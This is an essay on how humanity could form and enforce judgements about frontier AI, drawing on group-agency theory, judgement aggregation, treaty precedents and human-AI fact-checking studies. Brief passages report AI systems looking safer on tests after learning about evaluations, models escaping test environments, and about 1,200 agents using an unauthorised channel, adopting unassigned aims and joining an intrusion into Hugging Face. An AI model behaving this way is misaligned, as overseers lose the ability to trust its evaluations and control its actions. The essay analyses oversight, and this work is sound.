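# Institutions to represent humanity's judgement over AI

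## Why AI raises the question of who judges for humanity

A few companies and governments decide how artificial intelligence (AI) develops, and the results affect nearly everyone. People who want more of humanity to have a say have proposed scientific panels, assemblies of citizens chosen by lot and other bodies, but humanity as a whole still has no way to examine an AI system and approve or reject it. The best-known petition on the subject, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, depends on such a judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published it in October 2025. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable,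 and until there is "strong public buy-in".

The statement's own site showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had gathered for the same petition. The Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters gives 134,015, without explaining the difference. The signatories are an unusually mixed group. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* listed the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, once an adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote that the statement only demanded adequate safety measures and was not a ban in the usual sense.

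Nobody has the job of declaring that scientific consensus or public buy-in has been reached. For scientific consensus, someone would have to decide which scientists count and how much dissent is acceptable. Public buy-in is even vaguer. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. That is decent evidence that the public had not bought in, but it gives little idea of what would count as buy-in. It could require a majority in one country or in most countries, and that majority could be of people who have studied the matter or of anyone who answers a poll.

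Some national politicians have since taken up the cause. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes a British bill that Alex Sobel MP introduced on 8 September 2026, and similar legislation that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced in the United States. But Miotti, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every nation. If so, a parliament that lifted its ban would be taking a risk on behalf of people who never elected it.

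### One person and one AI system

Judging an AI's work is hard even for one person, let alone for humanity. An engineer might ask an AI agent to rewrite a payroll program overnight and find 10,000 new functions in the morning. Reading them all would take most of the time the agent saved, so she reads a sample. If one function is faulty and she reads 200 at random, she has a 2% chance of finding it. She can also run last year's payroll through the new code and compare the results, but this would miss a fault that only a new tax rule would trigger.

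The engineer could instead go by the agent's record, which is how most people trust a surgeon. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses Joseph Raz's version of this idea: an authority can be legitimate even when people do not follow its reasoning, so long as they can assess how well it has done. But the engineer can assess only work whose quality eventually becomes visible to her. Test scores may also make the agent look better than it is, because a model that has learned about tests can look safer on them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks.

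Amplified oversight is the proposal to give the engineer AI help with checking the program. A second system might read all 10,000 functions and show her the five most doubtful, each with an input that makes the code fail. Or two systems might argue opposite sides of whether the program is fit to use, with the engineer as judge. Both arrangements rely on the hope that confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it. The engineer still decides by her own standards, but she is better able to find things out, check them and understand them. Amplified oversight is therefore a form of epistemic enhancement, which means improving those abilities in a person or a society. A system that only told her to accept the program would not qualify, however accurate it was, because she would know no more about the code.

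An AI checker is less useful when it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose the agent and the checker each miss a certain kind of fault one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss one such fault in a hundred. If they learned from the same data and share a blind spot, both can miss as many as one in ten. This is correlated error, the mistakes that many judges make together because they rely on the same source. Researchers have begun to test AI-assisted checking, but the person in these experiments usually has one task, a standard for doing it well and the authority to accept or reject the result.

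### When the overseer is a society

A society has none of those things ready-made. In November 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that much would depend on how "humanity acts" over the next year, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But the actors are companies, ministries and voters, often working against each other, so humanity does not act in the sense that the engineer does when she rejects a program.

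More knowledge would not settle every disagreement about AI. Suppose perfect checking showed everyone that a new system will probably yield a cure for a fatal disease within two years, but carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe. Someone dying of the disease and a healthy parent of small children could both accept this and still disagree about releasing the system. Großmann separates the problem of deciding what AI systems should aim at from the problem of finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. Amplified oversight helps with the second problem, but it would not resolve the disagreement between the patient and the parent.

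Großmann adds the further complication that humanity's judgement changes over time and that AI may cause the change. For example, daily contact with AI systems might make people more willing to accept AI agency. If the public were consulted after ten years of such contact, the systems it was asked to judge would have shaped some of its opinions.

The people who understand a new AI system best mostly work for the company that built it, so everyone else has to delegate. Societies often delegate to bodies such as central banks and constitutional courts. Rost points out that this works because a legislature or an electorate can monitor the delegate, assess the results and take the power back. The relationship risks reversing when the delegate understands the public far better than the public understands the delegate. Rost has in mind a future superintelligence with governing authority, but a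 milder version of the problem already seems to apply to a public that depends on a company's account of its own product.

A society makes many separate decisions about AI. One firm trains a model, another builds it into a product, a ministry buys the product and millions of people use it. Each may check their own part and be satisfied. But Großmann argues that AI systems that are each aligned, meaning they act as people intend, can still form a harmful collective. A thousand engineers could each approve a payroll agent without approving an economy in which agents set everybody's pay.

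### The case for an institution, and four objections

The argument for building something new rests on four premises.

1. Frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, exceeds what individuals can check.
2. Its effects fall on everyone.
3. Its users and developers cannot judge for everyone.
4. No existing body both knows enough and speaks for all.

AI produces work faster than any staff can read it, which is the best evidence that individuals can no longer check it. In September 2026 more than 20 authors, among them Hinton, Bengio, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, published a paper on AI that does AI research. According to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, they expect that once AI reaches expert level in this work, a single developer could direct the equivalent of millions of top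 researchers. Anthropic says AI already produces 80% of its code.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is not convinced that anything so dramatic is happening. In October 2026, scientists from 34 countries asked for a new oversight body after several AI models broke out of test environments and reached outside systems. LeCun did not sign their appeal. According to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, he attributed the incidents mainly to engineering errors. If he is right, competent engineers could have prevented them, and the remedy is better practice inside the companies. He may well be right about the incidents, but better practice would not address the volume. Repeated engineering errors, in systems that few outsiders can inspect, are also a weak reason to leave inspection to the engineers.

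The September paper warns that a sudden acceleration could threaten human control of AI and erode the checks on power within and between states and companies. Most AI poses no such threat. A scheduling tool affects a hospital, and a tutoring program affects a school district. Rost uses the principle of subsidiarity as one of six tests for any AI in a governing role. It holds that authority belongs at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively, partly because governing oneself has a value of its own. Rost also notes that many overlapping authorities can experiment and back each other up, and that a single body above them would reduce this. These seem to be sound objections to a world authority over AI in general, but they leave a case for one over a few decisions whose consequences would cross every border, above all the decision to build superintelligence.

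Decisions about AI that affect outsiders can't always be left to the people who make and use the systems, as a hypothetical from Großmann illustrates. A drug company asks an AI system to optimise a protein interaction for a therapy, and on present knowledge the request is harmless. Later, a pathogen turns up that depends on a closely related interaction, and the same capability could now help someone do harm. Neither the company nor the developer has been careless, but they could not see the risk to outsiders and had no mandate to accept it on their behalf.

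Developers also have a stake in who judges for humanity. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. In the same report, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, warned that even if developers succeed, superintelligences would obey "a tiny handful of people".

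One objection is that perhaps nobody can judge for everyone. Values conflict, so an institution would have to favour some people's over others', much as a company does. A common reply is to look for a fair process instead of the correct values. Großmann answers that this only moves the problem, since somebody must then define fairness. It does move the problem, but people can agree on a process more easily than on values. People who will never agree about religion have agreed on elections and juries. The objection still applies to any body that claims to voice the one true view of humanity.

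AI companies understand the technology but have no mandate to decide for humanity. The United Nations General Assembly comes closest to having a worldwide mandate but has little technical knowledge, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI reports but does not make decisions. A single body may not need both knowledge and a mandate if ordinary law can connect the people who understand AI with those who have the authority to decide. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that existing legal frameworks can deal with short-term gaps in accountability if code is traceable, duties of oversight are strict and there is financial security against harm. According to TVN24, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, similarly considers the EU's AI Act sufficient to manage the risk from uncontrolled systems.

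This is persuasive for the payroll program. But liability mostly comes after the harm, and it requires a defendant who can pay and a court that still functions. Chesterman limits the claim to the short term and thinks superintelligence may force a deeper change in law.

### Institutions that needed people

A new institution would also have to keep its influence as society changes, and there is an argument that this is becoming harder. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they could not function without human participation. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on human labour and thought. A government that relies on taxes from workers has reason to keep them educated and productive, and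 soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, so people mostly produce things for other people.

AI that can replace workers, soldiers and officials removes institutions' dependence on people. Firms and ministries that keep people involved fall behind rivals that replace them, and each replacement looks sensible to whoever makes it. This can happen without AI rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable. Elections could continue while governments have less reason to respect the results.

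The closest existing case Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to citizens because it does not need their taxes. They also explain why taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income may not be enough. People could meet their basic needs, but they would rely on a state that no longer needs them.

The argument applies to any assembly or council for humanity, which could have a good charter and seats for every region but no way to make anyone act on its judgements. Among other remedies, Kulveit and colleagues want faster and more representative democratic processes and ways to measure how much influence people still have. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan, and they doubt that more direct democracy alone would be enough.

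One criticism is that they overstate how well today's systems serve people. They open by claiming that these systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want, but do little to establish how well. In a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions in the United States, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Other scholars have disputed that result. If it is even roughly right, most people had little influence before AI arrived, and an institution that only preserved present arrangements would not give them more.

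Kulveit and colleagues could accept much of this, since their argument needs only some dependence that AI can remove. The oil comparison is weaker. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive a change in where the money comes from. But Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes, so the example is only modestly reassuring.

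### Four tasks

Any institution meant to judge for humanity must do four things or assign them to someone else: establish what is known, form a judgement, put it into effect, and answer for it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* touches on three of these.

Its demand for scientific consensus is about establishing what is known. Whoever does this work needs access to the companies' systems and has to report disagreement honestly, including LeCun's. They might find, for example, a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, but that would not settle whether the risk is worth taking.

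Scientists have no special standing to make this judgement. Rost takes this argument from the philosopher David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing more than other people gives someone the right to rule them. The statement's demand for public buy-in is an attempt to secure that right, known as legitimacy, but buy-in could mean anything from a favourable poll to the considered recommendation of a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lot hear evidence and deliberate.

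Putting a judgement into effect requires steering power, the authority to change how developers build AI, for example by inspecting them, approving their systems or ordering a pause. The statement's signatories ask for a prohibition but leave open who would enforce it. Voluntary promises are a weak alternative; six companies signed safety commitments with the White House in September 2026, but TVN24 noted that these came with no means of enforcement. In the October letter, scientists called for a body that would set safeguards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious incidents. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), who range from the American Federation of Teachers to the Congress of Christian Leaders, go further and ask for independent oversight with the authority to prohibit and override.

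If the prohibition ends because a body declares that the scientists agree and the public consents, and the scientists turn out to have been wrong, the statement includes no way to hold anyone accountable for the decision. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, breaks accountability into three parts: outsiders can see what the institution did and why, a forum can make it justify itself, and somebody can impose consequences. Splitting the four tasks among separate bodies should help, since each could catch the others' mistakes. But Rost finds that safeguards which work independently in ordinary institutions begin to fail together when the thing they oversee is vastly more capable, because they all depend on the same ability to oversee it. For example, an assembly, an inspectorate and a later inquiry might all rely on one panel's report, and all three would miss any error that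 nobody outside the panel could detect.

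## When a group can hold a judgement and act on it

In philosophy, an agent is anything that has a picture of how things are, an aim for how they should be, and the capacity to act on both. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) takes this definition from the philosopher Christian List, and it doesn't require an agent to be a single person. List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argue that some organisations really are agents, distinct from their members. A shipping company can judge that fuel prices will rise, aim to stay profitable and order its ships to slow down, even if several of its directors expect prices to fall. A group agent is a group organised so that it holds reasonably consistent judgements and acts on them over time. Collective agency is the ability to form a judgement as a group and act on it.

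A group needs more than joint action to hold a judgement and act on it. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a child in the water, whom none of them could rescue alone. They act jointly, but there is no fact about what the group would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A lifeboat service, by contrast, has a standing purpose, a way to decide what each emergency requires, and a crew who go along with the decision.

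Crowds and markets can also do things that no member could do alone. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, gives the examples of a mob storming the Capitol and of buyers and sellers standardising the price of milk. But the mob has no settled view that it tries to keep coherent, and the market forms no judgement about whether the price is right. People who merely agree do not form an agent either. The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* endorse the same text, but they have no way to answer as a group whether a particular model counts as superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute could answer only for itself.

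A collection of individuals can start to resemble a group agent without anyone planning it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was supposed to be testing in isolation in July 2026. The agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and took on aims they had not been given. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) treats it as a safety problem when systems accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals that no single system has. It is debatable whether the 1,200 agents formed one, but they were more organised than the people on the beach.

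Pettit's conditions for group agency don't require consent. Members must knowingly play their part, but they might do so only to avoid starvation. A regime that conquered the world could be an excellent group agent, so an institution would still need a source of legitimacy other than group agency.

Some philosophers deny that a group can hold a judgement or act on it. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* cites H. D. Lewis, who argued shortly after the Second World War that only individuals act and answer for their actions. On this view, "the company decided" is shorthand for what various people in the company did. The best reason to doubt this view comes from a puzzle about voting.

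### Three votes on releasing a model

Suppose a panel of three must decide whether a company may release a new AI model. Its rules allow release if and only if the tests are reliable and the remaining risk is acceptable. Amir thinks both conditions are met. Beth trusts the tests but finds the risk too high. Carlos could accept the risk but doubts the tests.

| | Tests reliable? | Risk acceptable? | Release? |
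|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carlos | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member has reasoned correctly. But if the panel takes the majority view on every question, it holds that the model meets both conditions and that the company may not release it. The company could fairly ask which condition the model had failed, and the panel could not name one.

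Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid and two that the defendant breached it, but only one may find both and hold the defendant liable. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma: a group may have to choose between following the majority on every question and holding a coherent view. Opinion polls could produce the same result for the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which sets two conditions for lifting its prohibition. Most people might think that scientists agree, most might think that the public consents, and most might still want to keep the prohibition, without anyone contradicting themselves.

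Changing the voting rule does not help much. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no procedure can guarantee rational group judgements while meeting three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for any combination of views, provided that each member's own views are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it counts everyone equally, so if two members swapped all their votes, the result would stay the same.
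- **Systematicity:** it treats all questions alike, so two propositions with the same supporters get the same answer.

A group's judgements are rational here if they are complete (the group takes a position on every question), consistent (it never accepts both a proposition and its negation) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows logically from its other judgements). The theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge two separate propositions and the combination of both.

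The panel of three shows why. Two members support each of the three propositions: "the tests are reliable", "the risk is acceptable" and "do not release". A procedure that counts people equally and treats questions alike can use only the number of supporters, so it must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself as the majority did. If it rejects them, it approves the release while denying both conditions for it.

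The proof extends to any larger panel with an odd number of members, because adding members in pairs, one who says yes to everything and one who says no to everything, keeps support for the three propositions equal. For panels with an even number of members, List and Pettit construct a tie between releasing and not releasing, which forces the procedure to accept both or neither.

The theorem shows only that no procedure of this kind produces coherent group judgements for every combination of members' views. Many combinations cause no trouble, so it doesn't follow that groups are usually incoherent. Organisations avoid the problem by relaxing at least one of the theorem's conditions.

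### What each escape costs

The panel could vote only on the two premises and apply its rule to the result. It would then release the model, although Beth and Carlos both object. It could at least explain its decision, but this method can also produce a decision that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so a vote on the premises commits them to buying the guard.

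Voting on premises also gives members a reason to vote dishonestly. Beth could block the release by voting against tests that she trusts. And somebody has to decide which questions are the premises. A member who is surer that a model is dangerous than of anything about test methods may treat the danger as a premise, and conclude that the tests must be poor because the model passed them.

Another solution is to let particular members decide particular questions. Suppose the panel lets Beth decide whether the tests are reliable, because she is an engineer, and lets Carlos decide whether the risk is acceptable. Both say yes, so the panel releases the model. But each of them alone would have refused it, because Beth thinks the risk is unacceptable and Carlos thinks the tests are unreliable. If they had swapped questions, both would have said no. Whoever assigns the questions may therefore decide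 the outcome.

List and Pettit describe a milder arrangement in which one member, or a few, step in only when the votes conflict, and the others can appeal. They compare this with company directors, who keep policy coherent but may face a shareholder revolt. Both arrangements sacrifice equality between members. That may be justified for technical questions about tests, but it is much harder to justify for acceptable risk, since there is no obvious expert on how much danger other people should bear.

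Deliberating first can avoid the dilemma without overruling anyone. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) proved that the paradox disappears when members can be placed in an order where, on every question, all the yes votes are at one end and all the no votes at the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are coherent. Suppose discussion convinces Carlos that the risk is too high. The three members still disagree, but Amir, Beth and Carlos now stand in order from most to least favourable, and the majority shares Beth's view that the tests are reliable, the risk is unacceptable and the model should stay unreleased.

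Discussion is not guaranteed to have this effect, and List and Pettit are unsure how well it brings people together. It may also make members less independent of each other, and Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument that majorities tend to be right, relies on that independence.

A group can also require a very large majority and otherwise take no position. With three linked questions, any threshold above two-thirds prevents outright contradictions. On a panel of three this means unanimity, so Amir, Beth and Carlos would have no collective view on any of the three questions. Whether that is safe depends on what happens when the panel takes no position. If the company may release its model unless the panel objects, a deadlock has the same effect as approval.

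Most institutions face the dilemma over months instead of in one sitting. In an example from List and Pettit, a political party votes in January for lower taxes and in June for more defence spending, and in September has to decide whether to cut spending on everything else. Pettit's remedy is a straw vote. Members vote on each new question, compare the result with their earlier decisions and, if there is a conflict, discuss which decision to abandon. If they can't agree, the group may have to dissolve. Competent committees already do roughly this. The straw vote seems the most suitable remedy for a body that would have to judge AI for years, because the members openly choose which majority to overrule.

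This also partly answers Lewis. A group that has repaired its views this way holds at least one judgement that most of its members voted against, so its judgements can't simply be shorthand for theirs. His moral point still holds, because individuals cast the votes and can answer for them.

### Whether humanity is a group agent

According to Collins, a group can bring about a result if each member can play a part in some pattern of behaviour that would reliably produce it. By this definition, humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable and can probably slow global warming. It could even have everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday.

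But humanity can't decide to do any of this. If every person on Earth separately resolved to halt climate change, their roughly eight billion decisions wouldn't amount to a decision by humanity, because each person would control only their own and no rule would combine them. Collins concludes that humanity can't have obligations either, though other philosophers disagree. Either way, saying "humanity must slow down AI" doesn't assign the task to anyone in particular.

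People sometimes coordinate without an organisation. Lawford-Smith's *What 'We'?* (2015) discusses a case in which passengers on a subway car could together stop an attacker. They share an aim and can see what needs doing, so they may manage without a leader. Climate change is different because people would need different roles and can't work out their own by looking around. Frontier AI seems to have the same problem, with the added difficulty that people disagree about the aim.

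Humanity could perhaps become a group agent, since Lawford-Smith's conditions are not very demanding. Someone has to set compatible goals and a procedure for assigning roles, someone has to assign the roles, and at least two people have to take the results into account in their own decisions. Humanity does not meet these conditions today, but not because of its size. Pettit's requirement that members knowingly go along with the group is harder to meet. People who had never heard of a world council could hardly be members of it. The council would be a group agent acting on their behalf, and it would need a theory of representation to justify doing so.

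The United Nations General Assembly is an obvious existing candidate. In February 2026 it appointed 40 experts to its new scientific panel on AI, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The Assembly has 193 members (AP, 2026), so 72 states took no part in the vote. It is a group agent because it has lasting purposes and procedures, and because it made the appointments even though the United States objected that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. But its power is limited to deciding matters inside the UN, such as the budget, and it can mostly only make recommendations to states. Its members are also governments, and each has one vote however many people it governs.

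The eradication of smallpox is a more impressive example. In 1959 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted eradication as a goal. Progress was slow until the WHO began an intensified programme in 1967. Mass vaccination was not enough in some countries, so health workers increasingly looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

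The smallpox campaign pursued one goal in many countries and changed its methods along the way, which the people on the beach were not organised to do. But the group that acted was the WHO working with national health services, and most of the people it vaccinated had no say in the programme. The task was also unusually well suited to joint action, because nobody wanted the virus to spread and everyone could recognise success. Governments found it much harder to act together once their aims diverged. In the 1990s they set deadlines for destroying the last stocks of the virus, held in American and Russian laboratories, and then repeatedly put the decision off.

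The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, comes closest to a judgement by the whole world that can change with the evidence. It committed states to cutting the chemicals that damage the layer, and every UN member has since joined. The parties can speed up cuts to a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the others, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. In practice they have relied on consensus, but the rule means they need not wait for every state to ratify each change. It helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and that substitutes became available. Frontier AI also has few producers, but it has no obvious substitute.

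Governments' reports under the treaty didn't reveal every violation. In 2018 scientists who had measured the air reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, although governments had reported almost no production to the treaty's secretariat.

### One body or several

The discovery about CFC-11 supports a serious case against any single judge for humanity. Societies correct their errors because people outside the deciding body can examine the evidence themselves, reach a different conclusion and act on it. A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and dozens of countries allowed it. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking for better evidence and never approved it, so Americans largely escaped the severe birth defects that doctors linked to the drug in 1961. A single world regulator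 might have listened to someone like Kelsey, but it might also have approved the drug for everyone.

People also notice different things. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, calls this distributed error detection. In the same public controversy, one person may see a safety risk, another a civil-rights issue and another a failing institution. A body that has to settle on a single account may lose some of these warnings. Törnberg adds that a group can cooperate well while its members reinforce each other's mistakes, and that more communication can lead them to agree too early. Among other remedies, he suggests that reviewers record their assessments before they see anyone else's. He proposes this for institutions of AI agents, but much of the research behind it is about people.

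Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. They want different branches of government to have AI systems that check each other and the private sector. For example, a labour department's system might examine a company's hiring algorithm for bias, and a court's system might examine the government's risk assessments.

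The discursive dilemma gives the pluralists another argument. A group only has to overrule some of its majorities when it needs one coherent answer. Suppose Amir, Beth and Carlos each regulated a different country. Amir would allow the model, Beth would refuse it because of the risk, and Carlos would refuse it because of the tests. Nobody would be overruled, and after a few years everyone could compare the results. This works less well if all three rely on the same report or the same AI adviser, because they may then make the same mistake. But that is a reason to give them separate sources, since merging the three regulators into one would make the problem worse.

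All of this assumes that each country's decision mainly affects that country. Kelsey's refusal protected Americans, but a country that refuses to build superintelligence gets little protection if another country builds it. The pace of frontier AI raises the same problem. If three of the four leading developers slow down, the frontier still advances at the fourth's pace, and the three fall behind for little benefit. All four might prefer a slower pace and still have good reason not to slow down alone. This problem comes from competition between developers, so it would remain with many AI systems, even if Evans and colleagues are right that policies against a single, all-powerful AI may be aimed at something that will never exist.

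Lawford-Smith gives a small-scale example of this. A car has broken down and needs three people to push it, but two of the three dislike the driver and refuse to help. Pushing alone would be pointless for the third, though she should push if the others become willing. Where acting alone is futile, Lawford-Smith advises people to become more responsive to each other or, somewhat more reliably, to form a group that can coordinate. Spain's representative made a similar point about states after the February vote. According to the United Nations, he said that AI requires governance frameworks that no state can build by itself.

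Even if a slower pace is desirable, developers and governments might agree on one without creating a group agent, much as the people on the beach agreed to form a chain, but they would need to revise the agreement often. A fixed limit on the computing power used to train a model would soon be out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount. If every revision needed every party's signature, the most reluctant party would decide when it happened. A shared pace therefore seems to need something like the Montreal Protocol's rule for faster cuts, which lets the parties revise a joint decision and bind those who disagree.

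This is a case for one body with a narrow job. Many bodies can continue to test models, study their risks and regulate most products, because each can do useful work whatever the others decide. The joint body could get the pace wrong. If it were too slow, patients everywhere would wait longer for cures, and no faster country would reveal the harm from the delay. So the body would depend even more than a national regulator on outsiders who gather their own evidence, as the scientists who measured CFC-11 did.

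## Helping a whole society to know more

After the 2018 report on CFC-11, other scientists confirmed the rise in emissions and traced much of it to eastern China. The work of a few research groups let every government in the treaty find out and check more. This is epistemic enhancement on the scale of a society, which aims to help the society form accurate beliefs about the questions it has to decide and explain why it holds them.

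Several other things can be mistaken for a society knowing more. Suppose a company publishes 10,000 pages of test results for a new AI model. The public has more information, but hardly anyone can get through it. A few dozen engineers read it and find a serious flaw, but ministers and voters can't tell them apart from the engineers who looked and found nothing. The engineers who found the flaw are better informed, but the society as a whole knows little more than before. Then an advertising campaign convinces nearly everyone that the model has the flaw. The society now believes the truth, but the campaign would have worked just as well if the model had been sound. If the society really knew more, its conclusion would depend on whether the model had the flaw.

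Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its paper *The good, the bad and the ugly* uses the term "epistemic flourishing" for a world where finding out the truth is easier than lying. The hopes it describes depend on AI that can read and check far more than people can. Whether such AI would help a society depends partly on what it does for individuals.

### What AI help does for one person

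Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to users, which careful human checkers had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, with the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. People recruited online, without special training in fact-checking, judged the same sentences.

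The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the average person 75.1%. A majority vote among the people who had judged each sentence raised their score to 80.6%, still below the AI's. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it got only 60.5% right, while the majority vote got 71.3%. Letting the majority vote decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a gain of only about 30 sentences over the AI alone.

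The researchers then gave different groups of people different parts of the AI's work on the doubtful sentences.

| What people saw | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear effect |
| The verdict alone | More accurate | No clear effect |
| The verdict and the AI's confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
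| Quotations, reasoning and the verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear effect | No clear effect |

People relied too much on the AI when it gave a verdict along with its reasoning or its confidence. They did best when they saw only the search results and quotations. When the AI was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and it did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used majority votes from people who had seen the evidence.

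The benefit of the evidence faded with practice. In a later round, people working unaided had improved to 82.7% on the full set, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing people everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them do worse than giving them no help.

Combining people with AI has helped less on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. People and AI together scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

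The potential gain was larger on the 3,957 safety-related items collected in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). Committees of three people scored 62.5% and the AI 65.3%, but always trusting the right one of the two would have scored 78%. The researchers tried 260 set-ups for choosing between the answers, and even with the best rule for each, the average result was slightly worse than using the better source alone. On the questions that the AI got wrong, unaided committees answered 36.7% correctly, while committees that saw three candidate answers from the AI answered only 20.6% correctly. This fits what Jain and colleagues found. The wrong kind of help seems to make people give up knowledge that the AI doesn't have, though this comparison was not randomised, so the help may not explain the whole drop.

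### When everyone asks the same adviser

Giving up that knowledge costs a group more than it costs one person. The reason lies in Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every member has the same probability p of being right, that p is more than one half, and that the members' errors are independent. For an odd number of members n, the probability that the majority is right is

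P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. The formula adds up the chances of every result in which more than half are right. Under these assumptions, P(n) rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

Three judges who are each independently right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98%. If all 101 follow the same AI adviser, which is right 80% of the time, each judge's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the group's falls from about 98% to 80%, because the judges now all give the same answer.

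The judges don't all have to follow the adviser for this to happen. Suppose each judge follows the adviser half the time and otherwise decides alone. When the adviser is wrong, each judge has only a 30% chance of being right, so the majority is almost certain to be wrong. The group is still right only about 80% of the time. The tipping point comes when each judge follows the adviser one time in six. A wrong adviser then reduces each judge's chance of being right to exactly one half, and the majority is no better than a coin toss on those questions.

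Real people were never as independent as Condorcet's judges, so the fall from 98% exaggerates what a society would lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence. If a convincing witness lies to a jury, adding jurors won't help much. In a revised version of the theorem that allows for this, the majority's accuracy levels off below 100% as voters are added, at a point that depends on how often the shared evidence is misleading.

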